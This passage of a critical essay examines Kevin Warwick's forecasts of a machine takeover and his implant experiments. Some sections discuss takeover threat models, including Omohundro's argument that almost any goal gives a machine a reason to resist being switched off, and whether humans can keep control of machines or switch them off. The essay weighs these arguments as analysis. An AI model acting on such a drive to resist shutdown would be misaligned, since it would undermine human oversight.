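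Warwick was right that the ability to copy skills matters. A machine can pass on what it has learned to any number of similar machines in seconds, whereas a person who can ride a bicycle cannot copy that skill into someone else. Twenty years later, engineers at Google had robots pool their attempts at handling objects. Google Research's *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* explains that a single robot would have needed far too long to gather enough experience.

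The Dwarfs offered much less support for the rest of Warwick's argument. They could not change their two instincts, so they could not develop a will to survive. A robot looked for its charger because an engineer had given it that behaviour. The publisher of the reprint, *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 2004), advertised robots that "behave as they wish with regard to human beings", but the Dwarfs had no rule about human beings. They sensed their surroundings only through a few distance readings, which would be much the same for a person's ankle as for a chair leg.

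### What "the brain power of an insect" means

According to the cover text of the 1997 edition, robots with the brain power of insects already existed. In the publisher's description, the insect was a wasp. Neither text gave a way to measure brain power. If it means the number of neurons, the claim was far off. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and a honeybee nearly a million, while a Dwarf needed only a few lists of probabilities. If it means behaviour, a Dwarf could do less than a wasp. It could avoid walls and find its charger, but a wasp can also fly, catch prey, build a nest and find its way back to it.

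Warwick's later work shows that a neuron count is a poor measure of ability. Warwick (2013) described growing around 100,000 brain cells in a dish and using them to steer a small robot around an enclosed area. The dish had nearly as many neurons as a fruit fly but could do far less.

Such robots were still worth building. Andrew thought they gave insights that computer simulations could miss, because a programmer easily assumes that floors are flat and objects uniform. The robotics group at Edinburgh University agreed, and its students were building machines to play rugby and sumo wrestling, according to Times Higher Education's *Sensors on hilly learning curves* (1997). But Warwick used his robots as evidence about the future of the human race, and a robot's ability to cope with a real floor doesn't support conclusions about that.

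### What the reviewers said, and how Warwick answered

John Durant, reviewing the book in the *New Statesman* in April 1997, complained that Warwick gave machines human motives. The chess computer Deep Blue had won the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov but lost the match. Warwick wrote that it had deliberately "let Kasparov win" after showing him who was the better player. Durant could not tell how seriously to take such passages. Deep Blue searched through possible moves and picked the one with the best score, and it had no means of forming an opinion of Kasparov. The passage is especially odd because Warwick insisted that machine intelligence was unlike ours. He seems never to have answered Durant's criticism. Two weeks after the review, Deep Blue won the 1997 match, which supported Warwick's claims about what machines could do but not his claims about their motives.

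Durant also asked why Warwick carried on with his research if he believed his own forecast. Warwick answered in Salon that he wanted to "maybe save the world" by linking human brains to machines, so that people could keep up. This explains his work on implants better than his work on robots. He could have added that the Dwarfs were too simple to endanger anyone, but that would have made them weaker evidence for his forecast.

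In *New Scientist* that May, Don Braben objected that Warwick built his case on intelligence without properly defining it. Warwick took up the subject in his next book on machines, *QI: The Quest for Intelligence* (2000), though not as a reply to Braben. According to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), he described intelligence there as "a complex multi-dimensional facility" that no single number can capture, and let readers adjust his proposed test to their own view of what matters.

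This is a sensible view of intelligence, but it weakens the argument of *March of the Machines*. Suppose a computer scores 10 at chess and 0 at finding its way around a building, while a person scores 5 at each. The computer wins by 6 to 5 if chess counts for 60 percent of the total, but loses by 5 to 4 if chess counts for 40 percent. "More intelligent than humans" therefore has no single meaning, and Warwick would have to show that machines will surpass people in the abilities that bring power, such as planning and persuasion.

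Andrew noticed a different problem with the definition. For most of the book Warwick equated intelligence with the power to dominate, which Andrew thought had "a flavour of tautology". If intelligence is the power to dominate, the most intelligent machines will dominate by definition. De Garis similarly defined artilects as machines beyond human control.

In the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000, the Russian reviewers Medvedev and Aldasheva called Warwick's predictions "grossly exaggerated". They regarded machines as man-made human organs, which extend what people can do as a spade extends the arm. They expected people to program AI to share human aims. A few machines might go wrong, much as a few people become maniacs, but people could use other machines against them. Warwick's remarks in Salon partly answer this argument. He said that computer scientists who think people can always determine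 what a machine will do have their "head in the sand". He had a point, because a machine that learns, unlike a spade, can behave in ways its makers did not foresee. The suggestion about using other machines was harder to answer, and Warwick did not address it there.

Andrew was friendlier and generally sympathetic to Warwick's approach. He thought the warning deserved attention, although he suspected that Warwick was "jumping the gun" and underestimated how much less adaptable machines were than living things. He was more worried about disasters short of a takeover. People might come to rely completely on machines that seemed dependable and then run into an unforeseen fault, or they might ignore harmful side effects because the benefits appeared first, as had happened with the car.

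### Does more intelligent mean in charge?

Thomas Donaldson, who reviewed the 1998 edition for *Cryonics* (1999), a magazine about freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, liked the chapters on robots but found the main argument "almost laughable". He wrote that the most intelligent people do not run the world and that no scientist with a Nobel Prize had ever led a nation. He added that educated Greek slaves taught Roman children and advised emperors, but the slave revolts came from lower-ranking slaves.

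These examples show that intelligence alone does not bring power within a species, but Warwick was comparing different species, where the gap in intelligence is much wider. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide. A lone person without tools is still vulnerable to a leopard. People came to dominate not only through individual intelligence but also because they could cooperate in large numbers and pass on what they learned. Machines that share their learning might gain a similar advantage, and the Reading experiment was a tiny example of how.

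Donaldson's better objection was that a machine would also need a desire to take over, and that desires "do not come automatically with intelligence". Warwick relied on evolution to supply the desire. Omohundro later made a stronger case, arguing that the desire needs no special source because almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. But to take over, a machine that resists being switched off would still have to judge that controlling people was the best way to protect itself, and have the means to do it.

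Donaldson also suggested that people could require machines to consult them before doing anything outside a fixed area. Warwick's arms race argument is a good reply to this. If missiles arrive in five minutes and a human decision takes ten, a system that waits for permission responds too late. But an automatic system can also destroy its owners by mistake, which gives armed forces a strong motive to keep a person in charge of at least their largest weapons. In September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly reported that a handful of American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, but a machine with authority to fire might have started a nuclear war.

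Warwick's claim that nobody can switch the machines off also went too far. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off almost all of the country's internet access for about five days. In March 2020 American stock exchanges halted all trading four times under rules designed to stop a panic. Such shutdowns are expensive and would do great harm if they lasted long, so Warwick was right that people depend on the machines. But people also depend on power stations and sewers without being governed by them, so dependence alone does not show that machines are in control.

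Andrew improved on Warwick's comparison between a machine and a brain by arguing that any machines that rebelled would face people working with all the machines that had stayed loyal. That makes a takeover less likely if the loyal machines really are loyal and are about as capable as the rebels. But if the machines were copies of one another, a single learned flaw could affect them all, so the ability to copy skills that Warwick demonstrated could put people at a disadvantage.

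His claim of near-inevitability may rest on there being so many chances for something to go wrong. If a takeover has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in fifty years is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64 \text{ percent}$$

and over a century it is 87 percent. This assumes that the yearly risk never falls. People learn from accidents, though, and might reduce it, or more capable machines might raise it. Warwick gave a good reason to worry about the risk, but he did not show which way it would go.

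In the most plausible version of Warwick's argument, machines would end up in control without being hostile or seizing power. People would let them make more and more decisions because the results were better, until nobody understood the systems well enough to overrule them. Warwick's remarks about banks and share trading fit this version, but the labour camps he described imply hostile machines, and readers were likely to remember the camps.

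### Warwick's dates against the record

Warwick's forecasts changed a good deal within a few years.

| Date | Forecast | Due by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1995 | A computer that matches some human thinking abilities | 2045 | Connor |
| September 1995 | Machines could begin to take over | 2100 | Connor |
| November 1996 | Possible "apocalyptic consequences" after 15 to 20 years | 2011–2016 | Reuters |
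| March 1997 | Robots with the brain power of cats | 2002 | Cover text |
| March 1997 | Robots more intelligent than people | 2007–2047 | Cover text |
| 1999 | Computers with roughly the power of human brains | 2019–2029 | Salon |

In the fourteen months between the first two dates in the table, the possible catastrophe moved about 85 years closer. It is hard to see what Warwick could have learned from the robots in that time to justify the change. The two forecasts from March 1997 may be bolder than he would have chosen, because publishers write cover texts to sell books. The publisher's description was bolder still, forecasting robots as intelligent as humans within ten years.

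The catastrophe had not happened by 2016, and the robot cats that the book promised within five years had not arrived by 2002. Swain (1998), in *The latest in silicon implants*, saw a large mechanical cat in the corner of the Reading workshop, but the typical home robot of 2002 was the Roomba, a disc that vacuumed the floor and turned around when it bumped into things. When the University of Reading (2007) announced a contest for humanoid robots, Warwick recalled that getting a robot to walk had seemed nearly impossible ten years earlier, when the book came out.

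This timeline was short even by optimists' standards. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, written in the mid-1990s, Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass people in about fifty years. For 2000 to 2010 he forecast only general-purpose robots that could carry out a billion instructions a second, a speed he compared to a reptile's brain. His forecast at least included a number that people could check. Ordinary desktop computers reached that speed by about 2000, but no robot with anything like a reptile's abilities came with them.

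Physical robots have improved greatly since then. Rao writes in *We Are the Robots* that advanced humanoids now move fluidly and dance better than he does. In April 2025 a humanoid robot completed a half marathon in Beijing in about two hours and forty minutes. Warwick's running robot, by Swain's account, had set off the wrong way at the whistle and fallen over a kerb. Yet no robot in 2026 could live on its own in an unfamiliar neighbourhood as a stray cat does, finding food, climbing fences and keeping out of trouble. Robots can do many things a cat can't, but if "the brain power of a cat" means a cat's ability to cope with the world, the forecast for 2002 has still not come true.

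Reasoning software has done far better. By late 2026 the strongest AI systems had surpassed nearly all people at mathematics and programming, about 29 years after the book came out and well within its range of ten to fifty years. Because that range is so wide, Warwick deserves more credit for the narrower estimate of 20 to 30 years that he gave Salon. Many experts of the 1990s would have called that estimate reckless, but it has turned out to be roughly right for thinking, though not for seeing and moving.

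Warwick got the order wrong. He expected machines to progress from the level of an insect to that of a cat and then a human, and he built wheeled robots as the first step. Instead, software learned to reason from the huge amount of text people had already written, while robots had no comparable record of how to move and handle objects. As a result, machines can prove theorems, but people are still needed to repair roofs and lay cables. This makes the human labourers in his 2050 scenario slightly less absurd, since their work would have at least some use to machines that outthink people but move poorly.

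## Warwick's implant experiments of 1998 and 2002

Warwick proposed two ways to avoid living under machine rule. Governments could sign a treaty to limit the machines, or people could connect computers to their own nerves and brains to share the machines' abilities. As a professor of cybernetics, he could do little about a treaty, but he could start work on the second option in his own department. In September 1998, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin*, he described a school of thought in which silicon implants would help people keep up with intelligent machines. He said the idea had been "a bit science-fictiony" until then, so he "had a go at it".

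Warwick reasoned that a person whose brain was linked directly to a computer might share the speed, memory and extra senses that he expected to put machines ahead. Such a person might also send thoughts to another brain without turning them into speech. He told Salon in 1999 that it was "a race against time", since people would need the link before the machines took over.

### The radio tag of 1998

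On the afternoon of 24 August 1998 a doctor, George Boulos, made a hole in Warwick's upper left arm, pushed in a glass capsule 22 millimetres long and 4 millimetres wide, and closed the cut with a couple of stitches. Warwick explains in *Upgrading Humans via Implants* that he chose the upper arm because he could wave it around if the signal was weak.

The capsule held a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag, a microchip with a small antenna and no battery. When Warwick walked past a coil of wire carrying an electric current, the antenna picked up enough power from the coil for the chip to transmit a number. A computer recognised the number and opened a door, turned on the lights or greeted him by name.

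The tag sent a number, but it had no sensor and touched no nerve, so it read nothing from Warwick's nervous system. The Christian Science Monitor pointed out that a smart card in his jacket pocket could have produced the same effects. In The Independent's *Professor has world's first silicon chip implant*, Warwick said that an implant was more permanent and secure than a card. Those may be good reasons to use an implant as a key, but they have little to do with keeping up with machines.

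Implanting the capsule in an arm posed risks that a card does not. Warwick told Swain that the chip exploded when he tried to sterilise it in boiling water. Acid did not work either, so he heated the capsule in an oven and took antibiotics. He kept it in for only nine days because he worried that the glass might break or move around his body.

Warwick was most struck by how the tag made him feel. He compared himself and the computer to Siamese twins, and when the tag came out he felt he was losing a friend. He wrote later that people with implants commonly come to see them as part of themselves. His account may reflect his expectations, since he had hoped to feel a bond with a computer and had just had an operation to create one.

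At the time Warwick claimed to be the world's first cyborg, a being that is part organism and part machine. He later set a stricter standard in *Homo Technologicus* (Warwick, 2016), where he put tags like his in a class of implants that leave a person's neural abilities unchanged, so the owner remains an ordinary human. According to Live Science's *Who was the first cyborg?*, he thinks he earned the name with his second implant.

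The tag raised a question about privacy, because the computer could record when Warwick came and went and where he was in the building. He told Salon that he had not felt watched, since the doors opened for him instead of closing. He thought people would go "headlong" into such surveillance because they liked what they got in return, and he expected them to hand power to machines in the same way.

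A couple soon asked Warwick whether a chip could track their autistic child, who often wandered off. He told The Christian Science Monitor that he did not dare reply, because the chip would infringe so much on the child's liberty. Ten years later he was more willing to defend the idea, and asked why parents who accept vaccination should not accept a tracking implant. A tag like his could have located a missing child only if the child passed close to a reader.

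### The operation of March 2002

For his second experiment Warwick needed a neural interface, a device that records from or stimulates nerves and connects them to a computer. In 1999 he planned to fit a collar around the nerve fibres at the top of his arm. His team eventually chose a more invasive device, the Utah array, a 4-millimetre square of silicon with 100 spikes, each 1.5 millimetres long. Each spike has an electrode at its tip that can get close to a few fibres, while a collar picks up the combined activity of a bundle.

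Warwick was mainly interested in the brain, but he said it was "a little bit safer" to experiment on a nerve in the arm (Warwick, 2007). Others had already gone further with patients who had a medical need. In late 1998, Swain reported, a disabled patient at Emory University in Atlanta was controlling a computer cursor through electrodes in his brain. Reading's claim to a first is therefore narrower than the word "cyborg" suggests. REF's *Interfacing brains with machines*, a case study for the official assessment of British university research, describes Reading's implant as the first in a human to use this particular array, by then called BrainGate.

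The neurosurgeon Peter Teddy led the two-hour operation at the Radcliffe Infirmary in Oxford on 14 March 2002, according to the University of Reading's *Implant to help research into treatment of spinal injuries* (2002). Collins, in *Couples' nervous system linked by implants in limbs*, adds that the surgeons had practised on sheep and that Warwick had only a local anaesthetic. The surgeons made a cut near his left wrist and used air pressure to fire an array of 100 electrodes into the median nerve. They made a second cut 16 centimetres further up, ran the wires under the skin between the cuts, and connected them to a terminal pad outside the arm. The team could use only 25 of the electrodes at a time, and the nerve has many thousands of fibres.

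Warwick wrote in Times Higher Education's *Don's Diary* (2002) that he did not need the operation and that it could permanently damage his hand. The project cost well over £500,000, and three technology companies provided part of the money. Such an experiment required approval from the local hospital authority and, where appropriate, from a research ethics committee. Warwick thought it odd that the rules required nothing more general when the issues were so complex.

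The National Spinal Injuries Centre at Stoke Mandeville was a partner, which gave the project a medical purpose. Warwick was open about also wanting "the upgrading of humans", an aim that was harder to win support for than medical research. *Minds, Bodies, Machines*, by Coleman and Fraser, quotes the phrase from *I, Cyborg*, his 2002 book about the experiments.

Warwick was the experiment's subject, a leader of the project and its chief publicist. He badly wanted it to work, and some of the results depend on what he said he felt. The risk to his hand is less of a concern, because an adult who understands such a danger may reasonably accept it.

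### Controlling a robot hand from New York

A nerve fibre carries information as brief electrical pulses. Each pulse slightly changes the voltage at any nearby electrode. Circuits on Warwick's arm amplified and filtered these changes and converted them into numbers, and a computer searched for the activity that accompanied a particular movement. Once the computer could distinguish a closing hand from an opening one, it could send the matching command to a machine.

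Warwick used the array to send simple commands, although critics had predicted that it would pick up only a useless "mish-mash of signals". *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2003) reports that he chose the direction of an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his hand. He also used signals from the nerve to change the colour of a piece of jewellery.

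*Homo Technologicus* describes the wheelchair as driven "by means of neural signals alone", but Warwick's hand was moving, so a glove with a switch could have read the same gestures. The implant would be more useful to an amputee, whose remaining nerve still carries commands for the missing hand. It would be less useful for reading the intentions of someone with a complete spinal injury, because the brain's commands never reach the wrist. For that patient, surgeons would have to place the array in the brain, or use it to stimulate the nerve and make the muscles contract.

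The best test of the two-way link used a robot hand with force and slip sensors on its fingers. Warwick had to grip an object with the hand while blindfolded. As the robot's fingers pressed harder, the computer sent pulses into his nerve, and he used these to judge how firmly to hold on. Warwick and colleagues report that he applied an appropriate force. The array carried his commands out to the hand and information about touch back to him.

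He then repeated the test from Columbia University in New York, with the robot hand still in Reading. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* gives the distance as 3,400 miles. The distance made the test more newsworthy but added little to the science. A signal in an optical fibre needs only about 55 milliseconds to travel that far and back, much less than a person's reaction time. MIT News had already reported in 2000 that monkeys in North Carolina moved a robot arm 600 miles away with signals from their brains. The newer part of Warwick's experiment was the sense of touch he received from the robot hand.

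Warwick's response to the stimulation improved considerably over the three months. He and his colleagues suggest that he learned to process the signals better. That seems likely, since brains also adapt to input from other devices, such as hearing implants. But tissue was also growing around the array, which could have changed how the current reached the nerve, and the two effects are hard to separate with only one subject.

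### An ultrasonic sense

The team also tried to give Warwick a sense that people do not have. They fitted ultrasonic sensors to the rim of a baseball cap and programmed a computer to send pulses into his nerve at a rate that depended on the distance to the nearest object. With nothing in range, there were no pulses. As an object approached, the rate rose in a straight line, and it stopped rising at 30 centimetres. If the sensors have a range of $D$ metres, an object at a distance of $d$ metres produces

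$$r = r_{\max} \times \frac{D - d}{D - 0.3}$$

pulses a second, where $r_{\max}$ is the top rate. To take easy numbers, with a range of 3.3 metres and a top rate of 30, an object 1.8 metres away would produce 15 pulses a second.

Warwick took several weeks to learn to recognise the pulses reliably, but then needed only five or six minutes to learn to use them as a guide to distance. In front of witnesses, he walked blindfolded around a cluttered laboratory, a little more slowly than usual. When somebody moved an object quickly towards him, it frightened him. He said the pulses did not feel like touch or movement, and that his brain linked them directly with something being nearby.

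This is probably the project's strongest evidence for Warwick's larger argument, because it suggests that an adult brain can quickly make use of information from a sense that people aren't born with. But the cap supplied only one number, roughly the distance to the nearest object, while a bat using echolocation can also distinguish between objects such as a moth and a leaf.

A person can also get that distance reading without a wire in a nerve. *Homo Technologicus* describes later experiments in which people had small magnets implanted in their fingertips. A coil around the finger made the magnet vibrate faster as an object came closer, which told the wearer how far away it was. Warwick classed these people as ordinary humans because the magnets did not connect to their nerves. But they received much the same information that he had, so his distinction hardly matters for this purpose.

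### Signals between husband and wife

Warwick's wife, Irena, had volunteered years earlier to take part. Swain reported that if people were going to read each other's thoughts, Irena wanted to be the first to read her husband's. Near the end of the project, a doctor put electrodes much simpler than his in her arm for one day.

*The Bionic Connection* (Selim and Drinkell, 2002) describes how the link worked. When Irena moved a finger, the electrodes picked up activity in her nerve. One computer detected the movement and sent a signal over the internet to another, which passed it by radio to the circuits on Warwick's arm. The array then stimulated his nerve, and he felt a tingle like a mild electric shock. If she moved her hand three times, he felt three pulses. The link also worked in the other direction, and Collins reported that when Warwick lifted his finger, it felt to Irena as if a bolt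 of lightning ran down her palm.

*Thought communication and control* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2004) calls this a first step towards thought communication, which would require implants in the central nervous system. It was a small step, because the link could carry little information. If Irena could either move or not move her hand in each half-second, and the computer never made a mistake, she could send 2 bits a second. Linguists have estimated that speech carries about 39 bits a second, roughly twenty times as much. The couple also had to agree on a code, as with Morse, before the pulses meant anything. When Christopher James of the University of Southampton ran a later experiment with brain signals, he credited Warwick with linking nervous systems but called his own work the first "true brain to brain interfacing".

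Warwick had hoped for much more. In 1999 he told Salon that a computer might store the nerve signals that went with being happy or stressed and play them back to him later. But the median nerve at the wrist carries touch, pain and commands to muscles. A nervous person's hand may tremble, and a computer could perhaps record the tremor from that nerve. Playing it back would make the hand tremble or tingle, but there is no obvious way it would also produce the mood.

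Warwick conceded that real thought communication would need a brain implant. John Chapin, a neuroscientist at the State University of New York, told Selim and Drinkell that it was "effectively impossible" even with one, because simple movements have a definite place in the brain while abstract thought and emotion are spread throughout it. Warwick replied that stimulating certain areas of the brain can already cause fear or anger, and that the brain adapts remarkably well to new signals. This answers Chapin on basic emotions but not on abstract thought, since making a person feel afraid does not tell them what somebody else is afraid of.

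Since then, brain implants have turned the words that paralysed people try to say into text on a screen, so Warwick was right not to rule out communication by implant. But these devices mostly read the brain's commands to the lips and tongue, which are the kind of movement commands Chapin thought an implant could read.

### The state of his hand

The array stayed in Warwick's arm for 96 days, until 18 June 2002. Surgeons removed it because repeated movement had worn out the connection where the wires passed through his skin. He had no infection and noticed no loss of feeling or control. The team also tested his hand function with the Southampton Hand Assessment Procedure, which times a person doing everyday tasks such as turning a key, and found no measurable harm. Tests after the removal showed no lasting damage.

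This was useful to know in 2002, when very few people had carried such a device. Philip Kennedy, who had implanted electrodes in the brains of five patients, told Selim and Drinkell that any observation on a human mattered in such a new field. But a single good outcome is weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the operation damaged the hands of half the people who had it, the first volunteer would still have a 50 percent chance of avoiding damage.

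### Would merging with machines help?

Neither implant improved Warwick's memory, reasoning or arithmetic, and he did not claim that it had. It would be unfair to dismiss the idea of merging with machines just because a nerve in the wrist carries little information, since he chose the arm for safety and wanted to move on to the brain. His argument therefore depends on what a much better link could do.

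Warwick complained in *I, Cyborg* that speech is serial, error-prone and very slow, and that people have to put their ideas into words that may not express them accurately. According to *Homo Technologicus*, a brain with a computer attached might calculate quickly, look things up on the internet, remember events that the person never experienced, use new senses, think in more than three dimensions, and exchange thoughts directly with other brains.

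A phone already does the first two. The literary scholar Jonathan Sawday objected, in an essay that Coleman and Fraser summarise, that people have always been fused with their tools. Warwick called it "somewhat flippant" to say that this makes everybody a cyborg, since a tool outside the body doesn't change the mind. He has a point about what it would be like to have such an implant, but his forecast is about power, which depends on what a person and a computer can do together, wherever the computer is. A direct link would have to be much better than a screen and a keyboard to change who has more power.

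It might be better at getting information in and out, but the person would still have to think about it. Suppose that human thinking takes up a share $h$ of the time needed for a job, and that a machine does the rest $k$ times as fast as a person would. The pair then finishes the job

$$\frac{1}{h + (1 - h)/k}$$

times as fast as a person alone. If the human share is 10 percent and the machine is 1,000 times as fast, the pair is only about 9.9 times as fast. A machine that can do the whole job by itself is 1,000 times as fast. Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law, and it means that the slowest part of a system soon sets the pace.

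A merged human could therefore become the slower part of the human-machine pair, and competition would then favour pairs that consulted their human less. Warwick made the same argument in *March of the Machines* about weapons that cannot wait for a person to decide. He could answer that the human's share of the thinking should shrink as the link improves. But if the machine ends up doing almost all of the thinking, the merger looks a lot like the takeover it was supposed to prevent.

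A slow partner may still be worth having if it notices what the fast one misses. In 2005 two amateur chess players with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers. For some years after that, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. The chess record supports merging with machines as a way for people to stay useful for a time, perhaps an important one, but not as a lasting answer.

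A two-way link also lets the machine influence the person. In *I, Cyborg*, Warwick imagined that within fifty years most human brains would be connected through a global network. People would draw on its memory and intelligence, and the network would call on its "cyborg nodes" to supply information or carry out tasks. He did not explain what would stop the network from giving more and more of the orders. *Homo Technologicus* asks whether people should accept becoming "mere nodes on an intelligent machine network", but leaves the decision largely to individuals.

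People who refused to merge would be even worse off. Warwick compared them to a cow that walks into a room full of humans and moos its objections. The humans ignore the cow, remove it and soon kill it, and he expected cyborgs to treat ordinary humans the same way. He had hoped his implants might help save the world, but on this account merging would save only those who merged. Everyone else would be ruled by cyborgs instead of machines, and by Warwick's own reasoning the cyborgs would be no kinder.

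The most persuasive part of Warwick's case is that the alternatives may be no better. He doubted that the world could agree to stop, and thought that if people stayed as they were, they might lose control to machines anyway. Someone who accepts both claims might reasonably prefer a risky remedy to none, but would still have to show that merging with machines lowers the risk. Warwick's account of the cyborgs' values gives some reason to think that the danger would just come from cyborgs instead of machines.

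### Implanted brain interfaces in 2026

Warwick told Scientific American in about 2008 that he hoped to have a brain implant by 2015. He seems never to have had one. Charles Higgins, an engineer and neurobiologist at the University of Arizona, had warned that Warwick might struggle to find a doctor willing to operate without a medical reason.

Surgeons have since put such devices in people with a medical need for them. The first patient to receive the BrainGate array in his brain, a 25-year-old man with paralysed limbs, used it to move a cursor and an artificial hand, researchers reported in 2006. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that four similar arrays turned the attempted speech of a man with motor neurone disease into text with about 97 percent accuracy. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, gave its first patient an implant in January 2024 and reported 21 people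 in its trials two years later. Fewer than a hundred people had received a brain-computer interface of this kind by the end of 2023, and the worldwide total is probably still below a thousand. By contrast, more than a million cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, have gone to people with severe hearing loss.

Most developers describe their implants as medical devices and don't mention an AI takeover. Musk is the main exception. Sapiens reports that he wanted Neuralink to help people merge with software and keep pace with advances in AI, and he was still giving a similar reason in 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued in a 2017 essay that merging with machines was probably the best outcome people could hope for. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, which Altman had co-founded to connect brains and computers, if possible without putting electrodes into brain tissue.

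There is also some evidence that an implant can improve a mental ability. In 2018 a team led from Wake Forest University recorded the patterns of brain activity that accompanied successful remembering, then used them to stimulate the same people's brains. Their scores on a memory test rose by about 35 percent. The volunteers were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and many had poor memories. Nobody has yet shown that a brain implant improves a healthy person's thinking.

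## How the press and other AI scientists judged the two men

Critics complained that Warwick's and de Garis's forecasts were wrong, that the two men courted publicity, and that their science lacked substance. Critics often made these complaints together, especially against Warwick, but each needs its own evidence.

### The Christmas Lectures of 2000

The Royal Institution in London chose Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures for 2000, and some scientists responded by calling him a "buffoon", Times Higher Education reported. The physicist Michael Faraday had started the lectures in 1825 to present science to young people, and later lecturers included David Attenborough and Carl Sagan. The lectures had long been televised, and parents could reasonably assume that whoever gave them was a leading authority. The institution's own pamphlet did not help Warwick's standing. It quoted Gillian Anderson,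 an actress in *The X-Files*, describing him as Britain's leading prophet of the robot age, which Times Higher Education noted with some amusement.

The computer scientist Simon Colton criticised Warwick in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (2000), written on behalf of Britain's Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour, which its committee described as the country's largest and oldest AI society. Colton called Warwick a "computologer", someone who uses computer science to tell the future as an astrologer uses astronomy. He also used the word for the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that computers would never be intelligent. The committee's main point was that Warwick was "not a spokesman for our subject", because most AI researchers did not share his opinions. Colton also complained that Warwick's 1998 implant trivialised serious devices such as pacemakers.

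Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000) reported that the committee had considered complaining to the advertising regulator about the Royal Institution describing Warwick as an AI expert, but decided against it. Alan Winter, the institution's director of operations, said it had received 28 complaints and that several looked remarkably similar. He called Warwick a respected academic and said the lectures were meant to enthuse young people, not to show off Warwick's research. Warwick said much the same.

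Colton's article appeared only a week after the first lecture, so he was objecting to the invitation. Ralph Rayner, who worked for a company in Swindon, had attended the whole series with his youngest son. His letter to Times Higher Education, *A Christmas cheer* (2001), called the lectures "balanced and thought-provoking" and complained that academics always seem to attack a scientist who reaches a wide audience. The letter is limited evidence because it gives only one parent's opinion, but Rayner had heard the lectures he was judging.

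The lectures covered the takeover, though apparently as a question. *RI Christmas Lectures 2000*, Windfall Films' summary of the three one-hour programmes it produced for Channel 4, asks whether robots are leaving humans behind. Warwick was more cheerful in *The race to control the robot*, an article for teachers, where he wrote that children who worked with computers and robots at school would "steer our existence in new directions". In *March of the Machines* he had told adults that a takeover was all but inevitable, and it is hard to see how both claims could be true.

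Colton had a good case that nobody should present Warwick as the voice of AI, but his case against the forecasts themselves was weaker. He cited no survey of what researchers believed, and he wrote that the society's members refrained from predicting the long-term future of AI, partly to discourage people like Warwick. That policy probably had the opposite effect, because journalists will ask somebody else if the people who know a subject best refuse to predict its future.

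### "Captain Cyborg"

The Register, a British technology news site, gave Warwick his lasting nickname, "Captain Cyborg". *Reg jealous of my success, claims Captain Cyborg* (2001) sets out the site's case against him. Its doubts began in November 1999, over the suggestion that a chip in his arm would send out impulses and control the arm's movement. The 1998 tag could do neither, and The Register was right to ask why the BBC, CNN and *The Times* had taken Warwick at his word. The site attacked him again when *Wired* put him on its cover in February 2000. It also reported moves to take him off the British Association's list of competent spokespeople.

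The Register also criticized Warwick's science. In August 2000 he announced that watching television could raise a person's IQ, while listening to classical music or talking to friends lowered it. The Register called the study a farce and pointed out that he was selling a book on intelligence. Its suspicion was reasonable, because people's scores vary by several points from one sitting to the next, and an activity just before a test may change their alertness without changing their intelligence.

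The Register also doubted Warwick's claim to more than 300 academic papers because its search found fewer than 50. The low count is limited evidence against the claim, since engineers publish much of their work at conferences, which the databases of 2001 covered patchily. Indexes now list several hundred publications by him.

The sharpest remark came from Blay Whitby, an AI researcher at Sussex, whom The Register quoted. Whitby said that for centuries people strapped on feathered wings and jumped off towers, and nobody counted the results as serious progress. He thought Warwick was a "tower jumper" too. The comparison fits the radio tag fairly well, but self-experiment can help a young science if the experimenter measures something. Otto Lilienthal jumped off hills in the 1890s, and the Wright brothers started from the measurements he made with his gliders. Warwick's team also took measurements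 in 2002. The Register had promised to eat its hat if a signal sent into Warwick's arm produced anything but a sharp reflex. Its prediction was wrong, because Warwick learned to use such signals to judge distance and grip, although he never managed to replay recorded movements or moods as he had hoped.

The Register could be careless as well as rude. Its *Captain Cyborg* (2001) counted him among a "string of fruitcakes" on a radio programme. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who had been writing against takeover forecasts since 1996, found that the site had published part of her private email and some off-the-record comments. Four years later *The Guardian* printed the same text and had to publish a correction. Bryson agreed with the critics about robots, but that hardly excuses how they used her words.

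Other journalists objected mainly to Warwick's self-promotion. *Scientific American* called him "something of a self-promoter", and the headline on Arthur's (2002) review of *I, Cyborg* in *The Independent* called his world "cringe-making". Warwick replied, in an interview that *The Register* quoted, that going out on a limb probably made a few people jealous, and that helping a blind person to get around mattered more than what some of the media thought. Jealousy may explain some of the hostility, but it does not answer the complaint about the IQ study.

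The University of Reading had hired Warwick partly for publicity, which he was very good at, and it seems to have liked the attention. In *March of the automatons* (2004), it advertised his interviews with CNN and several other broadcasters about the film *I, Robot*. In 2005, members of the British parliament proposed a motion congratulating him on attracting students to science.

### How journalists and scientists treated de Garis

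De Garis faced less criticism than Warwick. *Wired* ran two pieces on him in 1997, one headlined "The Architect of Man's Demise", and the Discovery Channel also took an interest. Unlike Warwick, he had not been invited to teach AI to children across the country, which may be why fewer colleagues felt they had to disown him.

When BBC News covered de Garis's CAM-Brain project in 1999, Igor Aleksander, a British neural network researcher, rejected its central assumption. The unsolved puzzles about the brain, he said, "are not puzzles because our neural models are not large enough" (quoted on Transhumanism Wiki). Aleksander was right about CAM-Brain, where adding modules did not help anyone work out what the modules should do. His objection holds up less well as a general rule, because the size of networks mattered a great deal once researchers had a training method that worked on very large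 ones.

Officials were more impressed with de Garis than Aleksander was. After de Garis moved to Starlab, the Brussels regional government gave him a grant of about a million dollars, which he said was more than a third of its research budget.

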